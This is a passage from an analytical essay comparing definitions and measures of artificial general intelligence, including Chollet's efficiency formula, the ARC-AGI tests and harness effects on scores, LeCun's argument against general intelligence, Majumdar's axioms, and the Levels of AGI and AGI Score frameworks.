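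intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and then average over all the tasks in the scope.

Generalisation difficulty is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the final evaluation differs from the training. It depends on how much information is needed to turn the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training into the shortest program that does well in the evaluation. If the second program is 100 bits long and it takes 30 bits of instructions to turn the first into it, the generalisation difficulty is 0.3. If the first program already does well in the evaluation, the difficulty is 0, because the task requires no generalisation.

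Chollet divides by prior knowledge and experience because developers can otherwise raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent, by building in the answers or giving it unlimited practice. Suppose systems X and Y learn a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with 1 unit of prior knowledge and reach the maximum skill of 1. X needs 4 units of experience, so it scores 0.5/(1 + 4), or 0.1. Y needs 99 units, so it scores 0.5/(1 + 99), or 0.005. They now play equally well, but X is twenty times as intelligent by this measure, and would probably do better if the rules changed. A third system, Z, practises on every position that will come up in the evaluation. It also plays perfectly, but it scores 0 because its generalisation difficulty is 0.

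Legg and Hutter would not penalise Z for how it acquired its skill. They say they don't care whether an agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments does so by a clever algorithm or by looking up the answers in a gigantic table. They also argue that efficiency does not belong in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

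This example isn't really an objection to Chollet's definition, because his formula has no term for brain size or amount of computation. The two definitions also agree more than they might seem to. Both give slow learners lower scores, since an agent loses reward under Legg and Hutter's definition while it is still learning. They disagree most about a system that already contains the answers. Legg and Hutter's definition is better for finding out what a system can do, and Chollet's for finding out how it would cope with something nobody had prepared it for.

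Chollet measures generalisation difficulty by the lengths of programs on a fixed universal Turing machine, so his exact formula is also uncomputable and dependent on the choice of machine. A system's score depends, too, on what counts as prior knowledge. Chollet counts built-in knowledge of the world but not built-in strategies for learning, which he regards as part of the intelligence he wants to measure. He admits that the line between the two is partly subjective. The brain's navigation mechanism, for example, could be counted as either. If system X had such a mechanism, worth 3 units, counting it as knowledge would cut X's score from 0.1 to 0.0625.

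Some people will also feel that efficient learning is only part of intelligence. A scientist who solves a problem after forty years of work may have learned no faster than anyone else, but we might well call the solution a work of great intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that our intuitive notion reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet wanted his definition to be a useful goal for research and a basis for new tests, and he does not claim that it is the one true definition.

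### From the definition to the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first of these tests, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with the definition. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid.

The design follows the formula by controlling for prior knowledge and limiting experience. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people probably have from birth or soon after. It includes small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that agents pursue goals. Each puzzle gives only a few examples of its rule. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are private, so that nobody can memorise the answers.

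This worked for several years. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI systems scored below 20% until 2024, when the leading competition entries passed 50%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, used the same format but required several steps of reasoning, and that year's competition winner scored only 24%.

Developers then found a new way to train skill into models. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, a developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a new one will probably resemble something in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle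 to colours in its reasoning, such as 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt did not mention the colours.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of actions, but gets no instructions and has to find out how the game works and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To make sure the games differed enough, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

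The score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people who were also new to the game, so trying things at random scores poorly even if it eventually succeeds. The number of actions stands in for the experience term in Chollet's formula. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. Internal reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty.

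### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best frontier models scored about 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. The results also varied with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

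| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At high effort, the gap between the harnesses is 45 points. More reasoning helped a lot when Astra had only its notes, but made almost no difference when it could keep its earlier reasoning. This suggests that much of the extra effort on the Standard harness went into redoing earlier reasoning. More reasoning also reduced the cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

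The same thing had happened with an earlier model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving GPT-5.6's reasoning and condensing its conversations had tripled its scores. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 completed all six levels with the new settings.

Chollet's definition applies to a whole system, including whatever it uses to update its state as it learns. By this definition, Astra with its reasoning preserved and Astra with only its notes are different systems, and one learns much more efficiently than the other. Neither score measures the intelligence of the model alone, and there is no such intelligence to measure, since the model couldn't play the games at all without a harness.

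Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the higher score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use, which is a good reason to prefer the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies. For comparing Astra with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because human players don't have to forget everything after each move except what they wrote down. The adapter would be unfair if it contained hints about the games, because the hints would then account for some of the model's skill, but the features that ARC Prize describes only help the model remember its own work.

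On the adapter, Astra learned unfamiliar games very efficiently. According to ARC Prize, it took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track what was happening.

This is strong evidence about the experience term in Chollet's formula but much weaker evidence about prior knowledge. Keeping the games private limits how much a model can learn about them in advance, but not how much it can learn from similar games, which developers had had six months to make by September. If Astra had practised on thousands of such games, some of its efficiency would come from that practice, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier tests. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, and the checks for novelty would have made it harder, but the number of actions doesn't show whether it did.

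ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its organisers say that a near-perfect score does not prove that Astra is an AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable. Aguilera Briones had also warned in June that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. A system that masters a new grid game in forty moves might still need far more practice than a person to learn to calm an angry customer.

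## The argument that no intelligence is general

ARC Prize's definition of AGI, like most others, assumes that people are generally intelligent and uses them as the standard for machines to match. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was a leading AI researcher at Meta, thinks that people are not generally intelligent either. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he used that phrase for the concept on a podcast in December 2025. In an earlier talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he more mildly called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialized.

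Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, developed the argument in February 2026. It has four premises:

1. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving about, seeing and planning.
2. People are bad at most other tasks and can't learn to do them well.
3. People don't notice this, because they have trouble even conceiving of the tasks they would fail at.
4. An intelligence that is good at only a small range of tasks is not general.

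It follows that human intelligence is not general, and that AGI is a misleading name for AI that matches it. This conclusion seems wrong to most people, perhaps because we don't notice the tasks we can't do. If we mostly think about tasks we can do, we will feel general whether or not we are. The conclusion doesn't depend on this explanation.

The evidence about evolution includes Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers easily do things people find hard, such as calculus, but struggle with things any cat can do. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that some tasks feel easy to us because our ancestors needed to do them, not because they are simple.

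Chess is their main example of a task outside our range. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player of all time, but computer programs play far better and are no longer particularly hard to write. Carlsen is therefore good at chess only by comparison with other people. LeCun's explanation, according to The Decoder, is that our brains don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves.

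This example shows that human chess is far from the best possible chess. It is much weaker evidence about generality, because breadth is separate from level of ability. A decathlete loses to specialist sprinters and javelin throwers, but is still a better all-round athlete than either.

Chess is also an awkward example for the argument. Our ancestors did not need it to survive, yet a child can learn the rules in an afternoon and improve for years. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that chess draws on planning and vision, which did help people survive. That is plausible, but surgery, law and programming also draw on abilities that evolved for other purposes, so we can learn a very wide range of tasks.

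### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues set three tests for a definition of the field's goal. The goal must be feasible, the definition must be consistent (whatever it defines as general must actually be general), and there must be a clear way to measure progress.

They argue that all the well-known definitions they examine fail. In their view, Legg and Hutter's is not feasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They call the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Chollet inconsistent because both rely on human intelligence as the model of generality. They object that OpenAI's definition covers only economically valuable work and that anyone assessing it would need an ever-growing set of tests.

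The argument is that no definition of general intelligence can pass the tests of both feasibility and consistency. A definition that covers every task fails because nothing could satisfy it, and one that covers fewer tasks fails because it isn't really general. This depends on "general" meaning "covering everything", which it usually doesn't. A general hospital doesn't treat every disease, but it treats a much wider range than an eye clinic does. If "general" means having a wide range, a definition of general intelligence can leave out some tasks without contradicting itself.

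### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that nothing can be good at everything. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly speaking, no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

For example, suppose a function gives a value of 0 or 1 for each of three inputs, so there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the first two values and has to guess the third. The "repeat" rule guesses that the third value will match the second, and the "switch" rule guesses that it will differ.

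| The function's three values | Repeat guesses | Switch guesses | Which rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Switch |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Switch |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Repeat |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Switch |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Switch |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Repeat |

Each rule is right for four of the eight functions, and a cleverer rule would do no better. Whichever two values the learner has seen, exactly two functions fit them, and those functions differ in the third value. Any guess is therefore right for one function and wrong for the other.

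More data wouldn't help. If there were a million and one inputs and the learner had seen the values for a million of them, the last value would still be 0 in half the functions that fit the data. Giving every function the same weight is like tossing a fair coin for each value, so the values seen give no information about the rest. Nobody could learn anything in a world like that, so it is not surprising that no learner would do better than another.

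Our world is more regular than that. Bread that nourished people yesterday will usually nourish them today. Suppose the two constant functions, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, each have 40% of the weight, and the other six share the remaining 20% equally. The repeat rule is then right 87% of the time and the switch rule 13%. If we instead give the 40% weights to the two alternating functions, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, the figures reverse.

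The theorem shows that a learner can succeed only if its assumptions suit the world it is in, and that the same assumptions would mislead it in some other world. In that sense every learner is specialized, but its assumptions can be very broad. A learner that expects simple patterns to continue may do well in physics, cooking and chess, even though it will fail on most mathematically possible functions. The Legg-Hutter score similarly avoids the theorem by giving more weight to simpler environments.

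Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This is a different argument, and it assumes that each task needs its own share. A child who has learned to add can do any of infinitely many sums without having set aside effort for each one.

The argument is stronger when tasks have little in common. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. They point to AlphaFold, a specialized system that greatly improved predictions of protein shapes. They doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could match such a specialist unless it had specialized parts. That exception weakens the argument considerably, because a system made of specialized parts can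 still be general as a whole, just as a general hospital can have an eye department.

### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the kinds of problem it is learning. But he thinks a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He believes this is approximately true of human brains and foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. The physicist David Deutsch makes a related claim when he calls people "universal explainers".

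Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused the two kinds of intelligence and say that people have neither. They doubt that the brain could run every possible program even with unlimited time and memory. Even if it could, they argue, their conclusion would hold, because real people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver" of the possible problems.

People who argue that no intelligence is general are right that ability in theory can be very different from ability in practice. Suppose a chess program examines 10 million positions a second. A person could follow the same program with pencil and paper, but at one position a minute, they would need about 19 years without sleep to do one second of the program's work. In theory this person can play better chess than Magnus Carlsen, but in practice they are too slow to finish a game.

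Hassabis's standard is also too easy to meet. An old home computer could run any program if it had enough time and memory, but it is not a general intelligence. Although he does speak of learning, which is harder than running a program somebody else wrote, a system that can run every program won't necessarily find the right one.

Goldfeder and colleagues set too high a standard for generality. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures made of a million dots that are each black or white. That number has about 300,000 digits, and the number of ways to sort the pictures into two groups is 2 raised to that number. A person can learn to separate pictures of cats from all the others, but could never learn more than a tiny fraction of the possible ways of sorting.

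Nearly all possible ways of sorting pictures follow no pattern, so a machine would have to store a separate answer for each picture, and there are vastly more possible pictures than atoms in the observable universe. Nothing else could solve these problems either, so our failure at them doesn't make us narrower than other possible minds. It also matters little in practice, since hardly any of these problems will ever come up.

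LeCun's side has shown that no finite mind is universal, which Hassabis had already accepted, and has made a good case that human ability is not a natural maximum. But it has not shown that people lack a wide range of abilities under ordinary limits of time and memory.

Hassabis also remarks that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747, and this is the best evidence that humans do have such a range. Even the chess example supports him, since people wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. None of this establishes how wide a range must be to be called general, or how to count the tasks in it.

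### Nine axioms for AGI

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to answer such questions mathematically. The paper defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a task distribution, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. A system is an AGI relative to these choices if it satisfies nine axioms.

| Axiom | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Reach a set level of performance on most tasks drawn at random from the distribution |
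| Adaptivity | Reach a set level on most tasks after limited practice |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks after practising on others |
| Compositionality | Usually manage two tasks in combination if it can manage each alone |
| Robustness | Usually do almost as well when a task changes slightly |
| Autonomy | Pursue high-level goals without reprogramming for each task |
| Tool use | Do better with tools than without them |
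| Calibration | Estimate its own chances of success accurately |
| Constraint adherence | Perform well while rarely breaking rules, such as safety rules |

The axioms of transfer and tool use each require an improvement of at least a fixed size. A system that did every task perfectly from the start, without tools, would have no room to improve, so it would fail both axioms and, oddly, would not be an AGI.

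Majumdar first proves that whether a system is an AGI can depend on the task distribution. He takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. The system counts as an AGI if the distribution puts all its weight on the first task, but not if all the weight is on the second.

The proof works for the breadth axiom, but only because a chess program has "breadth" when the distribution contains only chess. The axiom was supposed to exclude that kind of system. Doing well at one task also doesn't guarantee transfer or an improvement from tools, so the proof doesn't show that the system satisfies all nine axioms. Since the definition already includes a distribution, we should expect whether a system counts as general to depend on it.

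Majumdar concludes that no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution of tasks, and that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify one. But another theorem in the paper counts against this conclusion. Across all possible weightings of a finite set of tasks, a system's lowest average is its score on its worst task. A system that scores at least 0.8 on each of ten tasks will therefore average at least 0.8 under any weighting, so we can make a claim about it by listing the tasks without weighting them. Majumdar is right to ask for weights when a system's scores vary widely between tasks.

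### What the other proofs establish

The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI. The proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate the breadth axiom allows. Suppose the axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks, and a system currently fails on none. Tasks it can't do would have to make up more than 5% of the distribution before it failed the axiom. A tiny change is enough only if the system is already close to the limit, which is true of any test with a pass mark.

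Another theorem, about robustness, is false as stated. According to Majumdar, a system fails the robustness axiom if a slight change to the tasks harms its performance on any fraction of them, however small. But the system still passes if the axiom tolerates harm to 5% of tasks and the change harms only 1%. The proof is valid only when the tolerated fraction is zero.

The result on transfer seems sound, but Majumdar interprets it backwards. The expected gap between a system's average score on n practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same distribution is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much the trained system depends on the particular tasks it practised on. If I is 1 and there are 200 practice tasks, the expected gap is at most 0.1. A smaller I lowers this limit, which makes practice results a better guide to performance on new tasks. Majumdar infers the opposite, that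 when I is small, good practice results can't reliably show that a system will do well on new tasks.

The most ambitious claim is that no computer program could always determine, from a system's description, whether the system is an AGI. The proof relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can always determine from a program's code whether it behaves that way.

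The difficulty Rice identified arises because a program may run forever. The systems in Majumdar's definition must stay within a time budget, so they always stop, and we can find out what they do by running them. If there are 1,000 tasks and each takes at most a minute, we can test a system on all of them in under 17 hours. With infinitely many tasks, we could test the ones that make up 99.9% of the distribution. A few borderline cases might remain uncertain, especially if the system behaves randomly, but that is a much weaker result than the paper claims.

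Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, so we can still prove things about particular programs. Majumdar also concludes that plans for AI to improve itself are ill-posed if they rely on the AI certifying that it is an AGI. But an AI might be able to prove what it needs to know about one particular successor. It could also keep whichever changes raised its scores, without checking whether it was an AGI.

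The advice to specify the tasks is good, but it doesn't depend on these theorems. Majumdar goes too far in calling it a category error to forecast a date for AGI without specifying a distribution. People often call a man tall without saying which population they have in mind, and context usually makes that clear.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they don't call such a system general. They also object to using human intelligence as the benchmark for progress.

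They think one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. This fits their definition, since the same way of learning could produce both specialists, as one medical school can produce both surgeons and psychiatrists. But many people would call a system general if it could learn to outdo us at everything we do.

The definition covers "any task humans can do", but the paper's abstract mentions only important tasks. The broader version fails the paper's own feasibility test, because a careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly and no machine could play it better. The narrower version avoids this problem but requires someone to decide which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined importance or usefulness. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards, but leave the choice to others because they think it makes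 little difference to their argument.

The weight given to each task can change which system counts as the faster learner. Suppose that system P needs 10 hours to surpass people at designing drugs and 90 hours to surpass them at nursing, while system Q needs 60 hours and 30 hours. If the two tasks are equally important, Q is faster, with an average of 45 hours against 50 for P. If drug design is three times as important as nursing, P is faster, with an average of 30 hours against 52.5 for Q. We can't say which system is closer to SAI until we have chosen the weights, so the problem of the task distribution arises again.

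If we choose economic value as the standard, SAI becomes similar to OpenAI's definition, except that it concerns learning. Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly reply that this isn't inconsistent, because they don't call SAI general. But their objection that OpenAI's definition would require an ever-growing set of tests also applies to SAI, because we can measure how quickly a system learns only by giving it particular things to learn, and new kinds of work will keep appearing. A random sample of tasks would make testing manageable under either definition, but someone would have to choose which tasks to sample from.

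## Definitions of AGI by comparison with people

The best-known definitions of AGI use tasks that people do and set the passing standard by human performance. OpenAI's charter uses the work people get paid for, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" ranks a system against skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues score it on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Each approach leaves choices open that can change whether a particular system counts as AGI.

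### Outperforming people at paid work

Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", but work can be measured in several ways. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Forty have desk jobs that pay $90,000 a year, and sixty have hands-on jobs, such as plumbing, that pay $40,000. A system that outperforms people at all the desk jobs and none of the others covers 40% of the jobs but 60% of the pay. The system is an AGI if work is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by the number of jobs.

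Excluding physical work lowers the bar considerably. A weaker system that outperforms people at only 24 of the desk jobs covers 36% of all pay, but 60% of the pay for desk work. The charter's wording doesn't exclude physical work such as plumbing, but *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests that OpenAI did not intend to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can stop working on robotics without changing its definition of AGI.

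Automation also changes which work is valuable. Suppose the first system does each desk job for $6,000 a year, while pay for the hands-on jobs stays the same. The market value of desk work falls from $3.6 million to $240,000, or 9% of the new total. The system no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work, even though it is as capable as before.

OpenAI could avoid this by fixing the value of each kind of work as of some year, such as 2018, when it published the charter, but then the choice of year would affect what counts as an AGI. Most of the world's workers in 1800 were farmers, so by that year's values a fleet of self-driving farm machines might be an AGI. The charter's definition requires breadth only because today's economy contains so many different kinds of work.

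The charter doesn't mention cost either. A system that drafted better contracts than any lawyer, but at ten times the price, would outperform lawyers under the charter's definition but wouldn't replace them. *A Definition of AGI* has a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more cheaply than people.

Morris and colleagues make two objections to defining AGI by economic value. Some abilities that we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. And a system produces economic value only when people use it, which laws or ethical concerns may prevent. The second objection doesn't quite fit the charter, because a system can outperform people in a trial without being put to use. It applies better to a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, which defines AGI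 as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out the charter's references to autonomy and economic value. A system that gave brilliant advice but never acted on its own could meet this description without meeting the charter's.

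### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. It classifies systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which they perform that well).

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
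| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
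| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

The ratings are approximate and date from 2023 and 2024. In September 2025 the group renamed the fourth level "Exceptional". The grid lists ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI that is already Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. Krakauer incorrectly reports that the framework put the systems of the time at Competent narrow AI rather than at any level of AGI.

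A "skilled adult" is one who has the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and a system programs better than 40% of those who can. It programs better than 94% of all adults, but it still isn't Competent. Morris and colleagues don't always follow this rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but their rule requires it to beat 90% of people who can draw.

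A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks. These include what Morris and colleagues call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills would make a system more general, but an AGI doesn't need them.

Morris and colleagues decline to say how many tasks a system must do well enough to qualify for a level. They expect the share to be very high but less than 100%, because people who are generally intelligent also perform unevenly. The choice can matter a lot for a system with uneven abilities. Suppose there are ten tasks, and a system is at the 99th percentile on six of them, the 60th on two and the 10th on the last two. If six tasks are enough, it is a Virtuoso AGI. If nine are required, it is only an Emerging AGI, three levels lower. A system at the 60th percentile on all ten tasks would be a Competent AGI either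 way.

The grid also has only two columns for generality, so it can't show that one general system has a much wider range than another. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into levels, which seems better for studying how systems become more general.

Unlike the charter, Morris and colleagues don't require an AGI to be autonomous. They grade autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from work done without AI to fully autonomous AI. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but a developer can still choose to build an AGI that acts only when asked.

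The grid is perhaps most useful for comparing definitions. Morris and colleagues match the charter's definition to Virtuoso AGI and several others, including Legg's, to Competent AGI. Legg's definition requires a machine to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can.

Rating a system on the grid still requires a set of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not propose. Aguilera Briones notes that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that both remain linked to Google DeepMind. A company that builds AI systems would then have a large say in how people rate them.

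### Marking machines on human mental tests

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a set of tasks. Their "AGI Score" gives 10% to each of ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and a score of 100% means AGI. The abilities within each area are also weighted. For example, in storing long-term memories, a system can earn 4 points for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. One sample question is about the main conflict in a film that the user showed the system last weekend.

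The scheme is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can mark a system by hand with the best tests available, and two markers may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these marks to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
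| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total score of 58. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 in mathematics and reasoning, but neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the models had to relearn the context in every conversation.

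In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for these two models. GPT-5's profile is probably a poor guide to newer systems. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for working out a hidden rule from feedback, whereas Astra learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median human tester.

### The problem of averaging

GPT-5's 57% is the average of ten equally weighted scores, and other weights would give quite different results. Leaving out long-term memory storage would raise the total to 63%, while counting that area as half the total would lower it to 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can be misleading, since a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

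In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean itself because it lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. If all ten scores are 50, both means are 50. If five scores are 100 and five are 0, the arithmetic mean is still 50, but the geometric mean is 0 because a single zero makes the product zero.

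Both belong to a family of means with the formula

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p)

where the s's are the ten scores and p controls how far high scores can offset low ones. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and when p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For just two scores, 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18.

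Fourati doesn't choose a single value of p. His "coherence" measure is the average of M(p) over all values from −1 to 1, or the area under the curve divided by its width. He applied it to the scores in the first version of *A Definition of AGI*:

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
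| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores should be 0, because it has a 0 for long-term memory storage. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with one in a million so that the formulas still work. The choice of replacement value has a large effect on the results, though it is supposed to be a technical detail. With 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been 39% and the coherence measure 36%. With one in a trillion, the geometric mean would have been 4%.

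The coherence measure also depends on the range of p. GPT-5 averages about 46% when p is between 0 and 1, and about 1% when p is between −1 and 0. The 24% is roughly halfway between the two. Fourati stops at −1 because he considers lower values too insensitive to gradual progress, but GPT-5's score is already almost flat across the negative half of his range.

He supports the measure by comparing it with other benchmarks. GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58% to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a set of hard reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard they are. An easier test could have agreed with the arithmetic mean instead.

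Fourati's criticism also does not change the definition of AGI. No score can be higher than 100, so any of these means reaches 100 only if all ten scores do. A system with no long-term memory is therefore not an AGI on either measure, though the two measures give different results for how close it is to being one.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

We can compare a system that scores 50 in all ten areas with one that scores 100 in five and 0 in the others, but the result depends on how many abilities each task needs. Suppose that a score of 50 in an area means a 50% chance of managing the part of a task that uses that ability, that these chances are independent, and that every combination of abilities is equally common.

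| Abilities each task needs | Tasks done with ten scores of 50 | Tasks done with five of 100 and five of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The arithmetic mean is right if each task needs only one ability. If tasks need more, it overstates what both systems can do, especially the uneven one. The geometric mean gives the uneven system a 0, which is too low, because that system can do over a fifth of the tasks that need two abilities. Neither mean is correct in general, because the right way to combine the scores depends on the tasks.

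Abilities also differ in how many tasks need them. A deaf person with full marks in everything except auditory processing would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean of 0, or 25% with Fourati's substitute for zero. But deafness does not take away most of a person's general intelligence. People need long-term memory for far more tasks than they need hearing. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still did well on intelligence tests but could not live independently.

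*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a minimum score for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or social interaction, instead of averaging across them. A system must reach every minimum to qualify for a level, so strength in one family can't make up for weakness in another. The minimums can differ, so a definition could require a good memory but very little musical judgement. However, the score for each family is the system's worst result on any of that family's tests, so one badly designed test could prevent a capable system from qualifying.

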